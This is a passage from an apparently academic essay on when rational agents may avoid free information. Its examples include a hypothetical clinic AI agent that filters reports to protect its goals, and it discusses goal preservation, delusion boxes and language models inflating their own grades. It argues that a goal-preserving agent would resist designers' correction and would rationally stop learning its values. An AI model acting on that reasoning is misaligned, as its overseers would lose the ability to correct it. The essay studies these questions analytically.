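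All this depends on numbers that a real agent may not have. It would need to estimate how likely a report is to change its goal and how bad the change would be. Emergent misalignment suggests that the likelihood can be hard to guess from the report's subject. If the agent imagines a terrible enough successor, with V_C at minus a million, the threshold is 0.00004 and it can justify refusing almost any report. An agent that refuses only the reports it expects to be unwelcome also risks biasing its beliefs. Refusing the winter report outright does not bias the agent's beliefs, just as never opening the billing reports did not bias the other agent's.

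### Why judge by present goals?

All the thresholds are based on how well the changed agent's acts serve the agent's current goal. The changed agent might do very well by its new goal, which raises the question of why the current goal should be the standard.

Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all systems that approximate rational economic behaviour will protect their utility functions from modification. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it goal-content integrity. An agent chooses among acts by predicting their results and judging those results by its present goal. Letting its goal change is one of these acts, or a consequence of one. A future self with the same goal will usually do more to achieve it than one with a different goal, so the agent chooses to keep the goal, even if it has no other attachment to it.

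A later text on Omohundro's website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It also describes exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might accept a change that preserves some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction. In both cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals, and accepts it because refusing would serve those goals less well.

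Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent at each step picks both an action in the world and its own next utility function. It values an action by the expected sum of its future utilities, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further step into the future. They define three kinds of agent, which differ in whose utilities they count and who they expect to make their later choices.

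| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or its future one | Seeks change |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Avoids harmful change |

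In one example, an agent whose task is to win at chess finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a function that returns 1 whatever happens in the game. An ignorant agent is indifferent between rewriting the function and leaving it alone, because it expects to go on choosing as it does now, so it may change its goal by accident. A realistic agent leaves the function alone because it foresees that it would play worse chess after the rewrite.

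For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in every course of events that can actually arise. To see why, suppose the agent is still choosing optimally at time t and considers a successor that would act worse in some case that might arise. Switching to that successor has a lower expected value than not switching, so an optimal agent won't do it, and the same argument applies at each later step. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that an agent won't modify its utility function if it makes only changes it gains from. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

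In this scheme, an agent that applies Good's theorem to information that might change its goal reasons like the ignorant agent. It uses its present utilities and assumes that a later self with the same utilities will make the choice. The agent in the threshold calculation is realistic, because it considers what its changed self would do.

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant it to learn its values by letting its utility function change, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. That would be an extreme protective filter, and the agent would be rational to adopt it. The argument for goal-content integrity applies equally to good and bad goals, so an agent that wants only revenue also has reason to avoid learning to care about patients.

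The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and always takes the best one. Billing reports don't come with such a label. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when an agent falls slightly short of the ideal. They measured how much value it loses, compared with what it could still have achieved from step t onwards. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε, the worst possible loss is of the order of 2ε/(1 − γ) and doesn't grow with time. If its choices fall short of the best by up to ε, the worst loss after t steps is

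min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ),

which grows exponentially until there is nothing left to lose.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the most an agent can achieve is 10. An agent whose utility function is off by 0.01 loses about 0.2 at any step. One that instead accepts choices 0.01 short of the best can lose only 0.01 at the first step, but the full 10 by step 67. Because of discounting, a total loss 66 steps from now counts for less than 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a change that leads to it. These are worst cases in a model where the agent can modify itself without limit and no human can step in. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. But the result suggests that an agent with a rough filter could let through exactly those updates whose effects arrive late.

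### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom's argument for goal preservation is supposed to work for any ends, so it can rely only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

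Suppose someone wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She paints half of it on Monday, gives up the goal that night, and leaves the wall alone on Tuesday. It is hard to name a moment when she had a goal and failed to act on it, because she worked toward the goal on Monday and no longer had it on Tuesday.

The common "wide-scope" reading of the rule of means-end reasoning supports this. It forbids intending an end and believing that some means is necessary for it while not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to comply. The agent can intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. Dropping the end therefore satisfies the rule. Critics object that the three don't seem equally rational. The last looks especially bad, because an agent that gives up a belief to avoid what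 the belief would commit it to is close to deceiving itself.

A natural reply is that the painter already goes wrong on Monday night. She still has the goal when she lets it go, and she knows the wall won't get painted without it, so she fails to take a necessary means to her goal, which is keeping it. Defenders of the timing problem answer that this means is special, because abandoning a goal leads to failure only once the goal is gone, and by then the failure doesn't count against her. But means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and an agent can neglect those long before the resulting failure. Someone who throws away her only paintbrush on Monday has already made a mistake, even if the wall isn't due until Tuesday.

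Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to have a goal. Some wants matter to us only while we have them. A person who loses the taste for cake loses nothing by eating less of it, so it would be odd to guard against the change. Other wants are about the world. A parent who wants a child to be safe next year wants this whether or not they will still care by then, and would refuse a pill that made them indifferent. The clinic's agent has a goal of this second kind if U ranks outcomes by how healthy the patients are, regardless of what the agent wants at that point. Such an agent needs no extra rule about goals over time, because its expected-utility calculation on Monday night already favours keeping the goal.

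So the timing problem shows that goal-content integrity doesn't follow from means-end coherence alone. But the threshold calculation still holds for any agent that cares about outcomes in this way and compares acts by its present utilities. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives separate support for a modest version of Bostrom's claim. Using decision theory, Gallow found that even when an agent's basic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases its choices towards preserving them. A bias is weaker than a requirement, though, and this result doesn't establish whether any particular AI system has goals of this kind.

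### Other reasons to stay ignorant

An agent can have reasons to refuse free information even if its goals are safe. Some come from how it handles uncertainty.

Wheeler describes someone who would pay up to €10 for a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, and would sell such a ticket for no less than €90. This person's credence in a German win is a range from 0.1 to 0.9 rather than a single number. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers to reveal whether "heads" and "Germany will win" are both true or both false. If the answer is yes, heads is exactly as likely as a German win, and if it is no, heads is as likely as a German loss. Either way, the person's credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect known as dilation. A bet that costs 40 cents and pays €1 on heads looked good before the answer but no longer does, and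 the person could have predicted this change. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise credences under the plausible decision theories for them. They prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to.

The theorem can also fail for an agent that can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell the direction only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, your evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so your credence that the number is even rises to 2/3, though it is in fact odd. Likewise, whenever the number is even, your credence that it is odd rises to 2/3. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or on even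 that returns $1 if you are right. Without looking, you would decline both bets. After looking, you would always buy the losing one. You could work out that the hand is at 53 if you knew exactly what your evidence was, but on this account of perception you don't. Some philosophers reject the account, but Ahmed and Salow's point is that Good's theorem isn't a platitude if it depends on who is right.

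Other people can also make information harmful. Wheeler discusses a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which one player does worse when informed. In a slightly simplified version, the first player can join or opt out, and always gets a payoff of 1 for opting out. The second player can play safe or pick one of two gambles. Each gamble is equally likely to be the right one, depending on a fact that neither player knows. If the first player joins, playing safe gives both players 2. The right gamble gives the second player 3 and the first 0, and the wrong gamble gives both 0. If the first player opts out, the second player's payoffs are halved.

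When neither player knows the fact, a gamble pays the second player 1.5 on average if the first joins in, so the second plays safe, the first joins in, and they get 2 each. If the second player learns the fact and the first knows this, the second will always pick the right gamble, so the first opts out and the second gets 1.5. The loss comes from the first player knowing that the second is informed, since the second player would have got 3 by learning the fact in secret. Something similar could happen with goals. If outsiders know that the clinic's agent reads every report, a supplier who would gain by changing the agent's goals can write reports for that purpose, and q will be higher than for reports written without the agent in mind.

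A goal-altering update is most like a conflict with one's later self. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study an agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time. The agent can consume something whose effect on its future welfare is uncertain, and it can learn about that effect for free, but it can't commit its later selves to a choice. They show that the agent may stop learning before it knows the truth.

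Suppose a cigarette will give you 10 units of pleasure tomorrow and later do either 40 or 15 units of harm, with equal chances. Today you weigh pleasure and harm equally, so you would rather not smoke, because either harm outweighs the pleasure. But tomorrow you will be impatient and count later harm at half its size. If you stay ignorant, the expected harm is 27.5, which will count for 13.75 tomorrow, so you won't smoke. If you learn that the harm is 40, it will count for 20 and you still won't smoke. If you learn that it is 15, it will count for only 7.5 and you will smoke, at a net loss of 5 by today's weighting. Learning the truth therefore leaves you 2.5 units worse off on average.

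In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is strictly Pareto better than learning everything, meaning no self does worse and at least one does better. People also avoid free information for less respectable reasons, such as keeping an excuse for acting selfishly, but the agent in this model keeps accurate credences and just stops learning more.

The smoker and the clinic's agent both distrust the later self that will use the information. The smoker's later self will be impatient with or without the information, which only changes what that self does. A goal-altering update, by contrast, makes the later self untrustworthy. A smoker who can commit in advance can solve the problem by learning the truth today and throwing the cigarettes away. The clinic's agent would have to commit before reading the report, because reading it could alter its goals.

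### Acting on an answer without learning it

An agent can make such a commitment if someone else reads the answer. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's advice with a weaker principle, Conditionality: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. Suppose you can bet on heads or on tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. Making your bet depend on the answer means choosing from four plans instead of two bets: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if not, or the reverse. Since the first two plans are the same as the original bets, the best of the four can't be worse than the better of those bets.

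This argument assumes much less than Good's. It requires only a consistent ranking of acts, not conditionalisation or even expected utility. The clock is not a counterexample to it, because a glance doesn't tie your bet to the hand's position in the way you would have chosen beforehand. Most importantly here, the agent doesn't ever have to learn the answer. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that can detect what a coin is made of and bet accordingly for someone who may never find out.

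The clinic's agent could use this to choose its winter plan. It would instruct a separate program to open the report and carry out whichever plan is right. If the program is reliable, this is worth 100, as much as reading the report would be if doing so posed no risk to the goal. The agent's credence in the first plan stays at 0.6, but the choice no longer depends on it. Similarly, a program could read the billing records and send a reminder to every patient in debt. The agent would then get most of the benefit of knowing that these patients skip appointments without seeing any bills.

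The delegate has to be trustworthy, and the same formula applies. If it goes wrong with probability d, and its acts are then worth 0, using it beats guessing if d is below 0.4. Using it also beats having the agent read the report itself if d is smaller than q and the two failures are equally bad. A simple program that matches records to rules has no goals to lose, so d might be very small. But the agent can't check the program's work against the reports without reading them, so it would have to judge the program by results, such as how many patients turn up.

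Those results can reveal the withheld information. If reminders go to exactly the patients in debt, an agent that sees the list of reminders can work out what these patients have in common. Whether this matters depends on how the information would have changed the agent's goal. A short list of names may be harmless if the danger was a side effect of training on thousands of pages of billing language. But if the danger was that the agent would draw a conclusion from the fact and then reconsider what it wants, inferring the fact is as risky as reading it. The agent would then have to avoid looking at its delegate's actions and their effects, which it needs to see to plan well.

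The agent must also decide in advance which question its acts should depend on. An agent that has never read a billing report may not know that debt keeps patients away, so it may never ask the program to look for debt. It could give a broader instruction, such as "remind whoever is most likely to skip", and leave the program to find the pattern. But to follow that instruction, the program must itself learn from the billing reports, and if it is capable enough to have goals of its own, the reports may change them.

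## Does a filter bias the beliefs of an agent that knows about it?

An agent that reads only the reports it likes will end up with comfortable, false beliefs if it forgets that it left anything out, as the clinic's agent did after discarding the records of patients in debt. An agent that remembers its filter and knows how it works can keep its credences calibrated by allowing for what is missing. However, this correction often leads the agent back to the belief it was trying to keep out.

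### Counting the gaps

Suppose the clinic's agent has a credence of 0.5 in the claim that most patients would rather be left alone than kept healthy. If the agent became convinced of this, it might stop valuing their health for its own sake. Ten patient surveys will come out over the winter. Each survey supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A survey is unwelcome if it supports the claim and reassuring if it doesn't. A separate program deletes every unwelcome survey before the agent can read it.

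If the claim is true, the program will typically delete eight surveys and let two reassuring ones through. A reassuring survey is four times as likely if the claim is false, so each one divides the odds on the claim by four. An agent that updates on these two surveys and ignores the deletions goes from even odds to odds of 1 to 16, a credence of 1/17, or about 0.06.

An agent that takes the program into account treats each gap as evidence too. A survey goes missing only when it is unwelcome, so each gap multiplies the odds by four. Eight gaps and two reassuring surveys give odds of

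4^8 / 4^2 = 4^6 = 4,096 to 1,

or a credence of about 0.9998. This is exactly what the agent would have believed after reading all ten surveys.

The agent that ignores gaps can predict which way its beliefs will move. Its credence in the claim falls with every survey it reads and never rises, whatever the truth is. An agent that conditionalises on everything it observes can't make such a prediction. Write H for the claim and e for each thing the agent might observe, counting a gap as one of them. Before the surveys come out, the agent's expected posterior credence (the average of the credences it might end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is) is

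Σ_e P(e) P(H | e) = Σ_e P(H and e) = P(H),

which is the credence it already has. With a single survey, for example, a gap and a reassuring survey each have a probability of 0.5. The gap would raise the agent's credence to 0.8 and the reassuring survey would lower it to 0.2, for an average of 0.5. An agent that ignores the gap would stay at 0.5 or fall to 0.2, for an average of 0.35.

The agent that counts gaps is also calibrated if the probabilities it starts from are right. Out of 100 cases like this one, the claim is true in 50, and 40 of those produce a gap. It is false in the other 50, and 10 of those produce a gap. So the claim is true in 40 of the 50 cases with a gap, which matches the agent's credence of 0.8.

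The agent doesn't need to know how many surveys were due. Suppose it knows only that the number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten. It would then expect about eight reassuring surveys if the claim were false and about two if it were true. Getting only two makes the odds in favor of the claim e^6/16, or about 25 to 1, and raises the agent's credence to 0.96.

### Filters with unknown rules

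The agent does need to know the filter's rule, as a version of an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) shows. Someone rolls a fair die and truthfully announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", tossing a fair coin to choose when both are true. Suppose you hear "1 to 4". A roll of 1 always leads to that announcement, but a roll of 3 leads to it only half the time, so your credence should be 1/3 in a 1 and only 1/6 in a 3. If you conditionalised on what the announcement means and ignored how the announcer chose it, you would wrongly give each of the four results a credence of 1/4.

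This shortcut is safe if the rule meets a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random, which requires every possibility compatible with an observation to have been equally likely to produce it. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, found that this condition holds rather infrequently. A program that deletes half the surveys at random would satisfy it, and the agent could ignore the gaps without bias, but it wouldn't protect the agent from this claim in particular. A filter that deletes only the unwelcome surveys breaks the condition.

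If the agent knows that something is deleting surveys but has no idea what the rule is, it can't calculate its credence as a single number. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* discusses a conservative approach, which here means considering every possible combination of results for the missing surveys. The agent's credence should be 0.9998 if all eight missing surveys were unwelcome and about 0.000001 if all eight were reassuring. A credence spread over that whole range is unbiased but doesn't help the agent plan.

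Language models may not make these corrections reliably even when they have the information to do so. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models became slightly more confident when given only part of the relevant evidence, much as they did when given all of it, and that their confidence didn't properly reflect how unreliable the evidence was. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot study with two stories whose characters don't fully cooperate with the investigation, found that models tended to notice conspicuous grounds for suspicion and miss less conspicuous evidence that cleared someone. However, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during training. None of this work directly tested whether a model notices reports that never arrived, as the clinic's agent must.

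### Adding noise

The program could make its gaps less informative by also deleting some reassuring surveys at random. If it deletes half of them, a survey goes missing with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. A gap then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The remaining reassuring surveys are as informative as before, but there are fewer of them.

| Reassuring surveys also deleted | Chance of a gap if the claim is true | Chance of a gap if it is false | Credence after the likeliest result if true | Credence after the likeliest result if false |
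| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that knows these rates is calibrated in every row, but it learns less as the program deletes more. In the third row, the most likely result is ten gaps whether or not the claim is true. In the last row, the agent is in the same position as the agent that never opened the billing reports.

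The agent can reach the result in the last row without any extra deletions if it ignores both the two surveys it received and the absence of the other eight. Its credence then stays at 0.5. An agent becomes biased when it updates on the reassuring surveys but ignores the missing ones. So an agent that can't or won't account for its filter should stop drawing conclusions from the filtered source.

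### A dilemma for protective filters

Suppose believing the claim would change the agent's goal. If the agent allows for the filter, its credence in the claim rises to 0.9998 and its goal changes anyway. If it ignores the gaps the filter leaves, its goal stays the same, but its credence in a true claim is only 0.06. The program can add noise, which protects the goal and keeps the agent calibrated but leaves it ignorant. It seems that a filter can protect an agent from a dangerous belief only by withholding information or misleading it.

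The dilemma is real, but it is less severe for some agents than for others, depending on how the goal responds to the belief. Suppose the goal changes only if the agent's credence in the claim rises above 0.9. A program that knows the truth could tell the agent that the claim is false in eight out of nine of the cases where it is false, and otherwise stay silent. Silence would then raise the agent's credence to

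0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/9) = 0.9,

and no further. The agent is calibrated, its goal is safe, and it usually gets the good news when there is any. A cruder program that deletes every unwelcome survey and 70% of the reassuring ones has a similar effect, since even ten gaps would raise the credence only to 0.89. The price is that the agent can never be more than 90% sure of the claim, even when it is true and matters for the patients. And if the agent's credence starts above 0.9, no filter that the agent allows for can guarantee to bring it down.

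This works for the same reason that a prosecutor can sway a rational judge. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a prosecutor can raise the chance of a conviction by choosing how to gather and present evidence, even if the judge updates perfectly. Bayes's rule fixes the average of the judge's possible credences but not their spread, so the prosecutor can make more of them land just over the threshold for conviction. The clinic's program does the reverse and keeps credences just under a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor commits to a method in advance, but *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a sender can do just as well without committing, even though the receiver knows that the sender may be hiding results.

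If the goal shifts gradually, in proportion to the agent's credence, noise can't reduce the expected shift, because no filter that the agent accounts for can change its expected credence. Noise can increase the expected shift if even a low credence causes a large shift. Suppose the shift equals the square root of the credence. An agent that learns the truth ends up with a credence of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected shift is 0.5. An agent whose credence noise keeps at 0.5 shifts by about 0.71, so learning the truth is better in this case. If the shift were instead the square of the credence, keeping the credence at 0.5 would reduce the expected shift from 0.5 to 0.25.

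The dilemma disappears if the belief is harmless and only the form of the material does damage. For example, the unwelcome surveys might be full of vivid, angry complaints, or training on thousands of pages of them might disturb the agent's weights. The program can then send a tally, "eight unwelcome, two reassuring", and the agent can safely reach 0.9998. The agent could also infer the tally from the gaps, so even the original filter would be enough. The agent is calibrated about the claim, but it doesn't learn anything else in the deleted surveys, such as which patients want to be left alone and why.

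Emergent misalignment looks more like harm from the form of the material, since training on nearly the same insecure code did far less damage when users had asked for it for a security course. The belief itself seems to have changed the model's answers in the case of the invented report on AI moral personhood. A summary in the prompt had the same effect, so replacing the training texts with a short, dry statement of the claim probably wouldn't have helped.

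Even a filter that leaves no revealing gaps may fail to keep a belief out, because the agent can infer it from other material. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models could infer facts never stated in their training data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. The clinic's agent might similarly infer what patients want from how many cancel appointments. To prevent that, the program would have to delete the cancellations as well, which would lose more useful information.

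### Can an agent bias its own inquiry on purpose?

Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that people who would like to believe a claim can't get themselves to believe it by collecting evidence selectively, as long as they know what they are doing and respond rationally to the evidence they find. Parfit thought this could work, and suggested that people who are trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

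Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the expected support for the claim afterwards is greater than its support now. The definition concerns evidence, so it excludes some easy ways to manipulate beliefs. If you print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans, you might end up more convinced than you should be, but your evidence would be the same. Salow also excludes cases where you lose information during the inquiry. If you ask a friend to tell you a year from now that you are popular, and then forget that you asked, the friend's remark will look like good evidence.

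With those cases set aside, Salow compares the selective reader to a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The juror knew that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts. If these facts are no more damning than the juror expected, they are no reason to think the defendant guilty, and if they are weaker than expected, they could even count in the defendant's favour. In the same way, someone who reads a creationist book in the hope of doubting evolution already expects it to contain some facts that are hard to explain. Only facts more impressive than expected will move this reader towards creationism, and the reader can't expect to find such facts.

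Choosing when to stop collecting evidence doesn't let you bias your beliefs either. Suppose you know that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and you decide to toss it until heads are ahead. This will happen sooner or later, but it isn't always evidence of bias. If heads first go ahead at 50 to 49, the result supports the fair coin. Such a late lead is less likely than an early one, but an early lead is usually only weak evidence of bias, so the two balance out on average.

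Salow's general proof assumes that evidence is always true, that you never lose any, and that your evidence always settles what your evidence is. The last assumption is the access principle. Given this principle, learning E is the same as learning that E is your evidence. The possible bodies of evidence then divide the possibilities into groups that don't overlap, so you can sum over them as with the surveys, and the expected later support equals the present support. The announcements about the die did overlap, since a roll of 3 was compatible with both. To repair the calculation, you had to include in your evidence which announcement you heard.

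If the access principle fails, you can rig your own evidence. You can read the unmarked clock only to within one place. Suppose you ask a friend to set the hand to 53 if people like you, and otherwise to toss a coin and set it to 52 or 54. If people like you, your evidence when you look is that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54, which you already knew. If they don't and the hand is at 52, your evidence rules out 54 but leaves 53 open, so your credence that people like you rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The same happens if the hand is at 54. Looking can therefore raise your credence that people like you but can't lower it.

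Salow finds this absurd and concludes that the description of the evidence must be wrong. He admits that the access principle is a radical conclusion, because it is hard to reconcile with the fact that people can be rational and still mistaken about what they have seen.

### When an agent can't tell what its evidence is

Evidence externalism is the view that your evidence can include facts about the world, such as that a wall is red, and not just how things look to you. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) argues that on this view, an agent that conditionalises can set up an inquiry that is certain to raise its credence in a claim, and can be rational throughout. Das accepts this consequence, which Salow finds absurd.

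In Das's main example, you are about to look at a wall and smell it. You are 99% sure that it is red and made of sandalwood. You give 0.5% credence to the possibility that it is a white sandalwood wall under a red light, and 0.5% to the possibility that it is a red wall of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. You know that nobody has played both tricks. Suppose that seeing a red wall in normal light gives you conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under a red light gives you no evidence about its colour, even though you can't tell the two situations apart. Smell works the same way.

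If there is no trick, you learn both facts, and your credence that the wall is red sandalwood rises to 1. If the wall is white, you learn by smell that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume trick and raises your credence to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If the wall is ordinary wood, you learn by sight that it is red, which rules out the white wall and raises your credence by the same amount. Your credence rises in all three cases, and you can know this before you enter the room.

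This makes a free look harmful. Suppose you must choose between a bet that pays $1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 99.25 cents. Before looking, you prefer the certain payment, because the bet is worth only 99 cents to you. After looking, you would value the bet at 99.5 cents or more and choose it. By your present credences, looking costs you a quarter of a cent on average, so you should refuse to look. Das proves that any updating plan that is certain to raise an agent's credence in some claim will lead to a decision like this. Such cases are another exception to Good's theorem that free information can't make a decision worse.

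You could resist the example by counting only how the wall looks and smells as evidence. Since it looks red and smells of sandalwood in every case, your credence would stay at 0.99. Das replies that someone with only this kind of evidence could never justify ruling out illusions, and would end up a sceptic about the external world. You could also conditionalise on the fact that you have a certain body of evidence, as with the die. But only the white wall would give you evidence that the wall is sandalwood but none about its colour, so you would have to conclude that the wall is not red sandalwood, although your evidence seems to support the opposite.

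Salow and Das agree that if evidence is always true, an agent is capable of open-eyed bias only if it can't tell what its evidence is. Das adds that if evidence can be false, even an agent that always knows what its evidence is can bias its inquiry. Suppose a wall is either red, or white but lit by a red light. Either way, looking at it would give you the evidence that it is red, so looking is certain to raise your credence that it is red.

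Software can avoid both problems if it keeps a record of its evidence. The clinic's agent can log every survey that arrives and treat "a survey with this text arrived on Monday" as its evidence, which is true even if the survey is misleading. The worry about scepticism hardly matters here, since the agent's designers can give it sensible starting credences about how often surveys mislead. It can then count the surveys that the filter removed. But a model that learned through changes to its weights may not be able to tell which documents it trained on, let alone which ones its developers removed, in which case it can't correct for the filter even if somebody explains it.

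An agent that can't trust its later credences may still be able to rely on a plan it made earlier. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more evidence is never worse than less for a resolute agent, one that is certain to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand. Before looking at the wall, such an agent would plan to take the 99.25 cents whatever it sees, so looking would do no harm. Being resolute would also help the clinic's agent with evidence that might mislead it. But it helps less against a goal-altering update, because an agent with a new goal may no longer want to follow the old plan.

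### Forgetting on purpose

An agent can also filter its own memory. People tend to remember their successes better than their failures, and *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models people who know this about themselves. In the model, a person who gets bad news about their ability can make themselves more or less likely to remember it, but can't invent good memories. They have a reason to forget the news because they expect to be impatient later and give up too easily, and confidence would help them persevere. Later, they know that they tend to forget bad news, but not whether they have forgotten any.

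Say a fraction q of people get no bad news, and the rest get bad news and remember it with probability λ. A person who remembers no bad news should think that there really was none with probability

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

Suppose 40 people out of 100 get no bad news and have an 80% chance of succeeding at a project. The other 60 get bad news and have a 30% chance, and each remembers the news with probability 1/3. Later, 20 people remember bad news and 80 don't. Those 80 include 40 who never had any and 40 who forgot it, so r is 0.5 and each of them estimates their chance at 55%. The 40 who forgot overestimate their chance by 25 percentage points, and the other 40 underestimate theirs by the same amount. The average error is zero, as it must be for people who correctly allow for their own filter. Yet 80 of the 100 people believe their chance is above the group's average of 50%.

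Many people in a calibrated group can overestimate themselves. This hurts the people with good prospects, because they can't trust their own good record. Bénabou and Tirole compare them to a ruler whose entourage doesn't dare to bring bad news. If everyone forgot all bad news, every person would estimate their chance at 50% and could learn nothing about their ability from memory.

An agent can also get stuck filtering. If the later self trusts its memory, forgetting bad news would make it badly overconfident, so the earlier self has a reason to be honest. If the later self already distrusts its memory, forgetting does less harm, and the earlier self forgets more. When forgetting takes no effort and people are moderately impatient, Bénabou and Tirole find three stable patterns (equilibria) for the same person: remembering everything, forgetting all bad news, and something in between. A person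 can be stuck in one pattern even though another would serve them better. An agent that represses memories to protect its goals could similarly keep filtering even though the memories it keeps no longer reassure it.

The errors stop cancelling out if people allow for their filter only in part. Bénabou and Tirole describe this with a number π from 0 to 1, which multiplies the term for forgotten bad news in the formula:

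r = q / (q + π(1 − q)(1 − λ)).

When π is 1, the average estimate in the example equals the true average of 50%. When π is 0.5, the 80 people without bad memories estimate their chance at 63%, which raises the average over all 100 people to about 57%. When π is 0, they take their memories at face value, and the average is 70%. So even an agent that knows about its filter will be biased if it underestimates how much the filter removes.

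### Choosing false input

The agents so far have wanted accurate beliefs, or something that depends on them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deliberately feed themselves false input. They imagine a delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its sensory input. They consider four idealised learning agents that want different things.

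The first agent aims to maximize reward, which is part of its input, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It will do this by the time its credence that it has such a box exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it could otherwise expect. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is 2/3. The second agent aims to reach a goal that its designers defined as certain observations, so it programs the box to display them. The third aims to predict its input correctly, so it programs the box to produce something predictable. Only the fourth, which aims to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself.

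None of these agents has to deceive itself, because an agent that programs the box can know that the reward it sees is fake. The reward-seeker can leave the rest of its input unchanged and still observe the world accurately. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace what they would have seen, so they can no longer observe the world. They could still be calibrated about what they don't know if they remember what they did. The problem lies in their goals, since none of the three cares about anything beyond its input.

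Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, observed something similar in two small open models that were rewarded according to the grades they gave their own work. The models learned to give themselves much higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially on summaries, where a good answer is hard to define. When the grades no longer determined the reward, the inflation shrank, though the models could still be significantly overconfident. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether its developers release it.

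A delusion box is no use to an agent whose goal concerns the world. If the clinic's agent wants its patients to be healthy, editing the surveys to show healthy patients doesn't improve their health and makes it harder to find the sick ones. Hibbard aims to produce such agents by defining their utility over their model of the world instead of their raw input. This works only if the model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than delusion boxes. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself in the head.

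## Does confidence in one's values justify ignoring arguments against them?

An agent that is sure of its values may think it can ignore any argument against them, since if the values are right, the argument must be wrong. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* retells a story by the philosopher C. S. Peirce about a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend reasoned that Peirce already accepted free trade as the true doctrine and didn't want to believe anything false, so he should avoid the paper's fallacies. This is clearly bad advice, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

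### The dogmatism puzzle

Saul Kripke set out the problem in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman put it into print the following year. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, gives the example of someone who knows that their copy of Hume's *Treatise* is on their desk, having seen it there this morning. The argument runs as follows:

1. You know that the book is on your desk.
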